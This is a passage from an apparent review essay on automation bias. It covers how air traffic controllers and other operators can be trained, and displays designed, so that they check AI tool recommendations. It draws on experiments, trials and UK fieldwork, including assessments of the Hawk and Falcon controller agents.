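The exercise may have helped only by changing people's estimate of the aid's error rate. In the missed-alarm experiment, the aid missed two of ten faults in one group's practice and none in the other's. Someone who started with no opinion and updated on that evidence would expect the aid to miss about 25% of faults in the first case and about 8% in the second. People with the higher estimate have good reason to watch more closely, even if they have learned nothing about how to recognise a failure.

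In the laboratory this did no harm, because the tool failed about as often in the test, where it missed 2 of 14 faults, as it had during practice. A controller who practised with that failure rate and then went back to a tool that misses one conflict in 1,000 would greatly overestimate how often it fails. Some controllers would waste time on needless checks, and others would notice within weeks that the exercise had been unrealistic and discount the whole lesson.

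Too much suspicion could also cancel the benefit. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the whole gain in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment would disappear if the training also made people reject an extra 0.8% of the correct advice, assuming that following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally serious. The Berlin papers do not report how often experienced participants rejected correct diagnoses. In the 2012 experiment, students with an aid got about 100% of the diagnoses right while the aid was reliable, so they can have rejected very few correct ones, but none of them had yet seen it fail.

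Another limit is that the participants in the published procedures were engineering students who had learned the task a day or two earlier. Each saw only a few failures, and the whole experience lasted hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work these effects develop over months and years. In a study by other researchers, 45 participants trained on a simulated process control task and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the test.

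None of these experiments involved licensed pilots or controllers, and there does not seem to be a comparable trial with either group. The effect on them could be weaker or stronger. A controller who has used a conflict alert for ten years may give little weight to one staged failure. But an experienced controller also knows what converging traffic looks like and may need only a reminder to look, while the students had to learn what each reading meant in a few hours of practice.

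### Practising a good check

Trainees can also practise checking without any emphasis on the tool's failures. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants collected evidence about the movement patterns of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid. Afterwards they could choose how much to collect and when to use the aid.

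The habit partly carried over. Once participants were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than they had during training, but they did better than on trials without the aid. Some of that improvement presumably came from simply having the aid, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the practice. Unlike the Berlin work, though, the study addresses people who ignore a tool that would help them. A controller who has only practised catching a tool's mistakes has had little reason to learn when it is worth using.

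Combining the two therefore seems sensible. A course could start with a short period in which trainees must open the relevant information and consult the tool every time, then let them decide for themselves while the tool sometimes fails.

### A simulator exercise for controllers

Suppose a control centre is introducing a tool that warns of conflicts and recommends a clearance to solve each one. The exercise below is a proposal built from the experiments above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Because protection seems to cover only the kind of failure that people have met, the first job is to list what this tool can get wrong. The developer's test records and reports from other centres are the best source. For this tool, the exercise might include four kinds of failure:

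- The alert stays silent because an aircraft turns when the software expected it to fly straight.
- The alert sounds for a climbing aircraft that the controller has already told to level off.
- The tool recommends a turn that solves the conflict but sends the aircraft towards a third flight.
- The tool recommends a height that is free now, although another aircraft already has clearance to descend through it.

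The last of these is included because of the students who looked at the information without taking it in. Each item on the display looks normal by itself, and the controller can find the problem only by comparing the recommended height with the other aircraft's clearance. Manzey and colleagues also found that people skipped more of the check when it took more steps. Students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. An exercise made up only of obvious errors would miss the cases in which people skip steps.

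#### How often the tool should fail

At a realistic failure rate, trainees might see nothing go wrong all day, but a high rate makes the tool seem less reliable than it is. Instructors could therefore use two runs. In the first, of 40 traffic situations, the tool fails in 8, twice in each of the four ways. This is the same 20% rate as in the Berlin practice runs, and the instructor tells trainees that it is far above the tool's real rate. The other 32 situations matter as much as the failures, because trainees also have to practise accepting good advice.

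The second run would take place on another day and be much closer to normal work, with perhaps 60 situations and a single failure at a point trainees cannot predict. They would also handle radio calls and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. This would test whether controllers still check the tool's advice when they are busy and it has nearly always been right.

#### What to tell trainees afterwards

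Bahner and colleagues gave participants feedback after every practice run because someone who overlooks a fault the aid missed may never learn about it. A controller who accepts a poor clearance may likewise see no bad result because the third aircraft happens to be early, and will remember the recommendation as a good one.

After each run, the instructor should ask what the trainee saw before deciding whether to accept the advice, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, and then replay the traffic beside a log of what the trainee opened. The question should come before the replay because people who see the answer may come to believe they had noticed it. If the log shows that the trainee opened the other aircraft's clearance but the trainee cannot say what it was, the instructor has found a problem that the log alone would not reveal.

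The feedback should report how often the trainee accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. An instructor who praises trainees only for catching the tool's errors will produce controllers who reject too much of its advice. When explaining why the tool failed, the instructor should also say in what kind of traffic the failure will recur and what signs would reveal it. Otherwise the explanation may only lead trainees to excuse the error, as the students in Dzindolet's study did.

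#### What to measure weeks later

The main test should take place at least six weeks after the exercise, during a routine simulator session, because trainees who know a session is about tool failures will be looking for one. The centre should randomly assign controllers to either the exercise or a talk covering the same four failures, since comparing volunteers with everyone else would mostly reflect differences between people who volunteer and people who don't.

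The session should record:

- which information controllers open before accepting a recommendation, and what they can say about it when asked
- how often they follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice
- whether they notice a conflict when no alert sounds
- how well they handle the rest of the traffic, which would show whether extra checking costs too much attention

Trust ratings are worth collecting but cannot replace any of these, because in the Berlin experiment trust recovered while checking stayed high. Some controllers should also face a kind of failure that the exercise did not include. If they do no better on it than the controllers who had the talk, the centre will have to repeat the training whenever an update gives the tool a new way to fail.

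Only the first failure each controller meets in the test gives a clean comparison. In the missed-alarm experiment the warned group had caught up by the second miss, so adding more failures per person would partly measure learning during the test. The trial therefore needs more controllers instead. If the real effect were as big as in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment (20.4% against 4.5%), a trial with one wrong recommendation per person would need about 67 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Many centres do not have enough controllers for this, so several would have to run the same exercise and pool their results.

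Researchers have shown that it is practical to test people long after training. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, used an earlier version of the same life-support simulation and retested people eight months after training, with no practice in between. Of the original 25 participants, 17 came back. Their performance did not show the general decline the researchers had expected, although on complex faults they concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the side jobs.

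That result concerns the skill of running the system. The habit of checking an aid may fade faster, because verifying a recommendation is a step-by-step procedure, and Sauer and colleagues note that people forget these more easily than continuous control skills. If the six-week test shows that checking has dropped, a short refresher may be enough. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, one wrong diagnosis at the start kept checking high for two hours, so a centre could first try a single staged failure in each routine simulator session and repeat the full exercise only if that did not work.

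## Changing how advice is shown and when the operator decides

A controller who learns in a simulator to check a tool's advice has to remember to do so months later, on a busy shift, when the tool has nearly always been right. Some researchers would rather change how and when the controller sees the advice. For example, the display could show how uncertain a recommendation is, or withhold it until the controller has formed a plan. These measures don't depend on memory because they apply to every decision.

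Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, take this view from medicine. They distinguish educational strategies, such as classes and simulator sessions about errors of judgment, from forcing functions, which interrupt doctors as they decide, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. They cite clinical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did.

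The on-screen prompt "Verify" did not help Skitka's students, though, perhaps because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so they couldn't tell from it which ones to check.

### Showing how confident the tool is

Many AI tools can attach a confidence score to each recommendation. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the tool is right, so that about 90% of recommendations scored at 90% are correct. Calibration can only be judged across many recommendations, because a single one is either right or wrong.

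The hypothetical tool from the section on trust is right in 96% of 800 routine cases and 66% of 200 bad-weather cases, and the controller alone is right 85% of the time in both. Suppose the controller follows the tool whenever its score is above 85%.

| Score in routine cases | Score in bad weather | What the controller does | Correct of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | Sets the tool aside in bad weather | 938 |
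| 90% | 90% | Always follows it | 900 |
| 96% | 90% | Always follows it | 900 |
| 80% | 66% | Never follows it | 850 |

With the scores in the first row, the controller makes the best possible use of the tool without knowing that weather matters. The scores in the second row are also calibrated over the whole set, because the tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but they don't help the controller choose between cases. In the third row the scores are too high in storms, and in the last row they are too low for routine advice. A useful score must therefore be calibrated and must differ between good and bad advice.

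The controller also needs to know their own accuracy. A trainee who is right only 60% of the time in bad weather should follow advice with a score of 66%, while the experienced controller should not.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how confidence labels affect people's decisions. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers where the researchers called the confidence calibrated, and by 2 points where they called it miscalibrated.

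In this experiment, "calibrated" has an unusual meaning: it describes a single answer that was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Eight answers fit this description, seven were the reverse, and five had medium confidence. Anyone who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would do well on the eight and badly on the seven. The gap between 20 and 2 points therefore shows that people believe confidence labels, but not how much they would gain from a real tool with calibrated scores, which would still give some wrong answers with high confidence. The high and low labels were a correct guide for only 8 of 15 answers, and people seem to have kept believing them.

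Participants also rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 out of 4, against 1.87 for low confidence), so a developer who adjusted a display to please its users could easily end up with an overconfident tool. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. But overstating confidence helps only if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight, and it would be hard to defend to a controller who is responsible for the result.

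Checking a tool's calibration takes a lot of data. After 200 bad-weather recommendations with a score of 66%, an air traffic control centre would know the true rate only to within about seven percentage points. It would also have to repeat the check after each update.

### A traffic light from other models

The best test with professionals is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026). Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case.

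According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the light depended on the average. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was between that figure and 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark were 80% and the models gave 90%, 70% and 65%, the average would be 75% and the light would be red.

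Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That would be about half of the 14-point gap in the trial of 44 physicians, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval ranges from a trivial benefit to a very large one.

It is unclear which cue helped. The benchmark figure might have made physicians more careful with every recommendation, or the light might have directed their attention to the recommendations that needed it. The reasoning about warning signs in the section on teaching suggests that the light helped more, but only a trial with separate groups for each cue could show whether it did.

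The errors were also planted, which may have made them easy for other models to spot. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training data may well make the same mistake and turn the light green. One of the three judges was GPT-5.1, so the model behind the advice was partly rating itself. Before copying the design, a hospital would need to know how often the light is red for the model's own errors, and whether physicians check green recommendations less than they would without a light.

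### Explaining the advice

An explanation is meant to show the operator why the tool recommends something, so that the operator can notice when the reasons are bad. But it can also make the tool look competent even when the reasons are bad.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for both effects by asking 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a judgment, saw the AI's verdict and decided again. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had pushed the verdict up or down. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

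Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a correct judgment to wrong advice 0.995 times on average and corrected a wrong judgment 0.6 times, so the AI's advice left them slightly worse off. People who saw explanations gave up somewhat more correct judgments, but the correlation was only 0.105, which could easily be due to chance with 200 people.

The paper's main claim is that explanations might do harm by making the AI seem more transparent. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, and those who found it more transparent thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct judgments. Transparency was also separately linked to giving up fewer, which partly offset this. Matschak and colleagues estimate the link from explanations to perceived transparency at 0.19, and the net link from perceived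 transparency to abandoned judgments at 0.17. Multiplying them gives about 0.03, a negligible effect. Participants also reported their attitudes in a questionnaire after the task, so some may have credited the AI with competence because they had already followed it.

Among professionals, the effect seems to depend on the kind of explanation they get. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with images. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats.

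| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they agreed with a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

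The ranked list may have misled doctors because it resembles the way they weigh possible diagnoses, so it could look as if someone had already considered the alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning gave radiologists something to compare with the image and their own knowledge.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and not always in the same cases. The step-by-step advice was also right slightly more often, so part of its benefit may come from better advice, not easier checking. An analysis that accounted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. They note that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most.

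According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), five experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This may explain many of the mixed results. For a conflict tool, a picture of the two projected paths and the point where they come closest meets this condition, because a controller can compare it with the clearances already given. A list of the factors that influenced a neural network probably doesn't, because the controller would still have to work out the traffic to judge whether "rate of climb, 0.4" is a good reason.

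Another idea is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete it themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

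### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to think before they accepted an AI's answer. In their experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, as in most tools. Others had one of three forcing functions. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds while the screen showed the AI as still processing the image.

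| Measure | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, yet overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people with a forcing function answered correctly about 67% of the time, against 72% for those who saw the suggestion at once. People with a forcing function rejected more bad advice but also seem to have rejected more good advice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which does more harm, following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

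Even with a forcing function, people did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who worked without AI. The three types of forcing function did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that deciding first works better than a pause or a button.

The more people trusted a design and wanted to use it, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues add that forcing functions mainly benefit people who enjoy mental effort, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoyed effort improved from 8% to 29% at finding the ingredient to replace, and the others improved from 9% to 26%. The first group benefited clearly more only when the replacement also had to be right.

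Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, especially among people who don't enjoy mental effort. In the experiments with logic puzzles and car prices, everyone decided before seeing the advice, and many still gave up correct answers. People who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues often made the opposite error and stuck with a wrong first answer. People may defend an answer once they have committed to it.

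*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that forcing functions still explain only the machine's choice. It proposes tools that help people test their own ideas instead. With such a tool, a controller would propose a climb to 36,000 feet and see which aircraft would then be too close, without receiving a recommendation.

A small experiment suggests that a system that comments on the user's own proposal may suit experts better than beginners. In *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025), 11 doctors and 10 medical students diagnosed forearm fractures in children with two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons for them, and the other commented on whatever the user proposed. When the system's output was wrong, the students did worse with the second system than with the first, and the doctors did slightly better. The difference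 between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), so it is at most a reason to run a larger study.

### Making the operator accountable

People tend to think more carefully about decisions they expect to have to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

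Extra accountability had not helped the airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator. Pilots already answer for their flights every day, so an experimenter can add little, while participants with no such duty may start with hardly any sense of responsibility. Controllers are much more like the pilots, so reminding them that they are responsible will probably achieve less than the 2000 experiment suggests.

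Tools can also weaken users' existing sense of responsibility. In Matschak and colleagues' experiment, people who held the AI more responsible for the result tended to abandon more of their correct judgments (a correlation of 0.32). The paper recommends showing users a message that the final decision remains theirs, and asking them why they accepted an explanation and changed their mind, but it tested neither measure. A fixed message would probably become as easy to ignore as "Verify", while giving a reason at least requires some thought about the case.

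Accountability can also push operators in the wrong direction. If a centre investigates every alert that a controller ignored but never the unnecessary turns made in response to alerts, its controllers will learn to obey every alert. If it investigates only cases where someone followed wrong advice, they will learn to distrust the tool. A centre that wants careful checking has to review both kinds of error, and examine how the controller reached the decision as well as how it turned out.

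### What fits into a two-minute warning

None of the experiments with these displays put people under the time pressure of a control room. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance, which is especially dangerous for a controller with a full sector.

A 30-second wait would use up a quarter of the warning time from a short-term conflict alert. Controllers also can't decide what to do before they see the alert, since it exists to point out a conflict they may not have noticed. The alert itself therefore has to appear at once.

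A medium-term tool that looks 20 minutes ahead could alert the controller to a conflict immediately but show its proposed clearance only after the controller has entered one or asked to see it. The tool could drop this delay automatically as the conflict gets closer. Managers who balance traffic flow usually have even more time, so a local manager could write down a preferred route or departure time before opening SMART's recommendation.

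Controllers would seldom have time for explanations in words. The step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words, which takes about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A drawing of the predicted paths takes far less time to read. A confidence label or coloured light is faster still, and is the easiest of these measures to keep in a busy control room. But a controller who sees a red light a minute before a loss of separation learns only that the advice is doubtful, and still has to find an alternative without the tool.

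### Whether a better display can replace training

A display can replace a reminder to check a recommendation, but probably not the skill needed to check it. In Buçinca's experiment, people working without the AI found the right ingredient in only 49% of the cases the AI got wrong, which limited what thinking harder could achieve. In medicine, forcing functions worked better than educational strategies, but those strategies taught doctors about errors of judgment, and the doctors in both groups already knew medicine. A pause won't help a controller who can't see that a recommended height conflicts with another aircraft's clearance.

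Some displays require training of their own. Operators have to learn what a score of 66% means, how it compares with their own record, and in which conditions the scores become unreliable. All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed at least 10 hours of training with language models, as the trial required. The trial therefore can't show whether the traffic light would help untrained doctors, or whether training adds anything when doctors already have the light.

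These experiments also don't show that the effects of a better display last longer than those of a lesson, which is the main argument for preferring the display. Each experiment lasted a single session. After three months, controllers might stop noticing a coloured light, or learn to type in any plan just to make the recommendation appear. In the Berlin experiment, students who had met one wrong diagnosis were still checking carefully two hours later. Both approaches need tests over months, ideally in the same trial.

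Whatever its other effects, asking operators to decide first creates a record of what they would have done without the tool, which ordinary work doesn't provide. A centre that asked for a first plan in even one in ten medium-term conflicts could calculate, from live traffic, how often each controller accepts good corrections and resists bad ones. Instructors would then know which controllers need more practice, and with which kind of error.

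## How controllers learn where a tool can be relied on

Controllers also learn about their tools without any course or special display, by using them every day alongside colleagues who use the same ones. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, describe how this happens in UK air traffic control. One of Procter's interviewees guessed that conflict alert was right "98% of the time".

Procter and Rouncefield used ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work in their usual setting and talk to them about what they are doing, partly to notice things the workers take for granted. They observed two UK operations rooms, where controllers direct live traffic, and simulator sessions for trainees. They also spoke to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college, for an hour on average. When other ethnographers studied UK controllers in the early 1990s, the main tools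 were radar and paper strips, and trust in technology hardly came up.

Operations room staff work in watches. A watch is a group of controllers, assistants, engineers and supervisors who share a repeating shift pattern and so learn how each other works. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers adjust to the person at the next desk. With a familiar colleague, they say less when handing over an aircraft and take shortcuts that save time and fuel. With someone newly qualified, they are more formal and spell out what they intend.

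### Trust contours

Experienced controllers know roughly where a tool is more dependable and where it is less so. Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern "trust contours", after the lines on a map. Lee and See would describe such trust as having high functional and temporal specificity.

One controller said that a tool could overload its user with possible conflicts for an aircraft the user wanted to climb, and that at least half of these "were never conflicts". The skill was in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts to know what was real". Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but that in a few situations it was better to watch it and not fully trust it: "I've been caught out here before."

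Both figures could be true of the same tool, because real conflicts are so rare that even accurate software can give many false warnings. The two controllers may also have had different tools in mind. Either way, a trainee learns very little from a percentage. The useful part of the second controller's remark is that there are particular places to be careful.

Controllers can recognise some unnecessary warnings more easily than others. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) separates false alarms, which have no justification, from nuisance alerts, which are correct under the tool's settings but stay on the screen because the software has not registered the controller's solution. A controller who has already dealt with the conflict can dismiss a nuisance alert with good reason. The controller would be wrong to dismiss it if the pilot misheard the instruction, or if the controller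 meant to give it but was interrupted.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it isn't and know what to do instead. This seems right, so it matters a lot how controllers learn where a tool is unreliable.

### How controllers know when to check

The 2026 paper describes what controllers draw on to avoid bad decisions:

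- their own experience, which teaches them the unusual cases in which a tool needs checking
- tips from colleagues about such cases
- an understanding of how the tool works
- other tools, which they compare with the one they doubt
- their training, which instructs them never to rely on tools alone when making a decision

Tips from colleagues matter because any one controller sees few failures. The controller in the earlier example met a wrong alert about once in 100 shifts. If 20 members of a watch handled as many alerts each and told one another what happened, that controller would hear about a wrong alert roughly every five shifts. Controllers told Procter and Rouncefield that they swap tips all the time, often after noticing a colleague use a tool differently.

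Controllers can't pass on tips about failures that nobody noticed, so a watch will probably know more about its tool's false alerts than about the conflicts the tool misses. A mistaken tip can spread as easily as a good one. Watches also differ in how they use their tools, as one controller confirmed, so a failure that one watch knows well may surprise another.

Cross-checking a tool against a second source is useful only to the extent that the two are independent. If two tools both assume that a pilot will level off as instructed, they will make the same wrong prediction when the pilot doesn't. The radar picture or a call to the pilot would be a better check.

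The rule against relying on tools alone resembles the instruction to verify that made no significant difference to the students Skitka studied. But unlike those students, controllers learn from experience and tips where a check is likely to find a problem, which they can't learn from an order to check everything.

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust architecture" for the combination of controllers' trust in one another, in the institution that trains and qualifies them, and in their tools. They argue that anyone who introduces an AI agent has to consider all three together. A controller who has sat beside the same colleague for years can guess how that colleague will handle a busy sector, but that guess may no longer be reliable if the colleague starts accepting an agent's suggestions.

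### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, which includes the fieldwork, is building such agents with a team of over 40 specialists, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. The agents practise in a "digital twin", a computer model of UK airspace. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that its developers had ten million past flight records to draw on. They also described a trial planned for 2026 in which an agent would receive live flight data but instruct only simulated aircraft, so that the team could compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

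Two of the agents are Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, talks with instructors and training materials. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and a second set shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising height. Falcon treats the sector as an optimisation problem. It represents each flight as a series of points and heights, generates many variations, and uses the better ones to produce the next batch until it has an efficient plan that meets the safety requirements.

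In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed both agents, Falcon and Hawk, to controllers in a series of simulated sessions. The controllers watched an agent run a sector and said aloud what they thought of it. When they looked at an aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that limited what the agent could safely do with it. For Falcon, the display also drew the agent's plans as lines on the map. Hawk works out only the next clearance, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of the clearances it had already issued.

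The markings helped controllers find mistakes in the agents' reasoning. In one case Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that speed, two aircraft ten nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile minimum, which is further ahead than even medium-term conflict tools predict. Without the marking, the controllers would have seen a cautious instruction and had to guess why Hawk gave it.

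In another case the controllers could see what Hawk was doing but not why. It kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have let return to its own navigation. They called this over-controlling.

The controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret. They saw a benefit in Falcon's complete plans for every flight but found them a lot to take in, even though they only had to watch and comment. This suggests that showing more information does not always make a tool more transparent.

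Understanding the agents did not make the controllers trust them. The controllers often judged that the agents' work fell short of professional standards, and trusted them even less when an agent repeated a mistake. One said that when an agent doesn't plan early for a pair of aircraft, "you become a lot more negative", and more so the next time. Procter and colleagues add that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not be trusted if its work doesn't meet controllers' standards.

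Separate assessments suggest that the controllers had good reason for doubt. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tested both agents on an adapted version of the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainees. Each agent ran three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor then decided the final grades.

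| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The agents failed on safety although the assessors recorded no loss of separation in their comments. Trainees learn to ensure separation, which means giving clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. For example, a controller may let an aircraft climb only to 1,000 feet below crossing traffic until the two have passed. The assessor noted one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. An agent that relies on turning an aircraft later may get through three exercises without a near miss, but it leaves no margin for a blocked radio frequency or a slow pilot.

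Some failures came from the limits of running an agent in real time rather than from its basic method. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could run in real time with an instructor. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blames limited processing power and expects better code to help. A controller working with the agent would still have had to deal with its short planning horizon.

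The instructors' grades are not fully independent of the controllers' opinions, because both groups learned the same job. But the instructors agreed with each other fairly well. At least seven of them separately scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59. They agreed at least as well about the agents' runs as about the trainees'.

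### Weaknesses in the evidence

The fieldwork shows that controllers have these habits and explains how the habits work, but it can't show how common they are. Even if the 12 controllers in the 2025 paper had been a random sample and had all described the same habit, more than a fifth of UK controllers could still lack it. The 2026 paper doesn't say how many people were interviewed. It is also based on two operations rooms, so it probably doesn't provide separate confirmation. The Hawk and Falcon findings are preliminary and don't include the number of controllers either. Nobody measured whether the markings helped controllers accept more good clearances and reject more bad ones.

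A bigger problem is that the controllers were describing their own competence. The one who had been "caught out" could recall only the occasions they had noticed. Memory can also be wrong, as with Mosier's airline pilots, who tended to "remember" cues that had not been there.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) offers a partial check on what controllers do, using US radar data around 497 conflict alerts. Of these, 47% were false, close to the UK controller's "at least half". The data showed no sign of the expected "cry wolf" effect, in which people who get many false alerts start to ignore true ones or react slowly to them. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation.

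This supports Procter and Rouncefield, but there may be another explanation. Controllers often responded before the alert sounded, so they had found the conflict themselves. They may have been good at watching traffic without being especially good at telling true alerts from false ones. If so, the result would not apply to a tool that finds conflicts too far ahead for controllers to spot, or to a job in which the tool does most of the monitoring.

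Learning through use doesn't work for everyone. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people had 50 trials to learn how much to trust an AI's confidence signals. They trusted it too much at first, believing it was about 65% accurate when it reported 50% confidence. Accuracy improved overall, but some participants did not learn. Controllers have years to learn, but they often get no clear feedback, because after turning an aircraft they can't see what would have happened if they hadn't.

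The tools in the fieldwork were also unusually easy to learn. Conflict detection works from the clearances that controllers have issued, so its weak points follow from a few assumptions that a colleague can explain in a sentence. A machine-learning model tends to be weak where its training data were thin, and those gaps may not match any type of traffic a controller would recognise. Even Hawk and Falcon don't test whether controllers can learn such gaps, because Hawk follows written rules and Falcon searches for an efficient plan. Falcon does hint at the difficulty, though, because Carvell and colleagues observe that it is more likely to seek highly optimised paths than "ordered and repeatable behaviours", and a tool that handles similar situations differently is hard to learn.

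### When an update moves the contours

Conflict alerts change slowly enough that a tip about them can stay true for years. Developers often retrain or revise AI tools, and each new version may fail in different places. Hawk's grades, for example, improved during 2025. In January the assessor found three cases in which aircraft did not reach the height agreed with the next sector, but in August every aircraft reached it. By then, a controller who had learned to watch Hawk's exit heights would have been checking for a fault the assessor no longer found, and would still have needed to check its safety margins.

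An update that makes the tool more accurate can even make the controller's results worse. The hypothetical tool from the section on trust gave 800 routine recommendations and 200 in bad weather. The controller alone was right 85% of the time in both conditions and had learned to follow the tool only in routine cases. Suppose an update raises the tool's accuracy in bad weather from 66% to 95% but lowers it in routine cases from 96% to 92.5%. The tool's overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but if the controller keeps following it only in routine cases, the controller's accuracy falls from 93.8% to 91%.

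| Version | Tool alone | Controller who follows it only in routine cases | Best the controller could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 900 correct | 938 correct | 938 correct |
| New | 930 correct | 910 correct | 930 correct |

The tool now gets 30 more cases right, but a controller who keeps the old habit makes 28 fewer correct decisions than before. Unlearning the habit recovers 20 of them. It does not recover the other eight, because the old version's errors were concentrated in cases the controller could correct, and the new version's errors are not.

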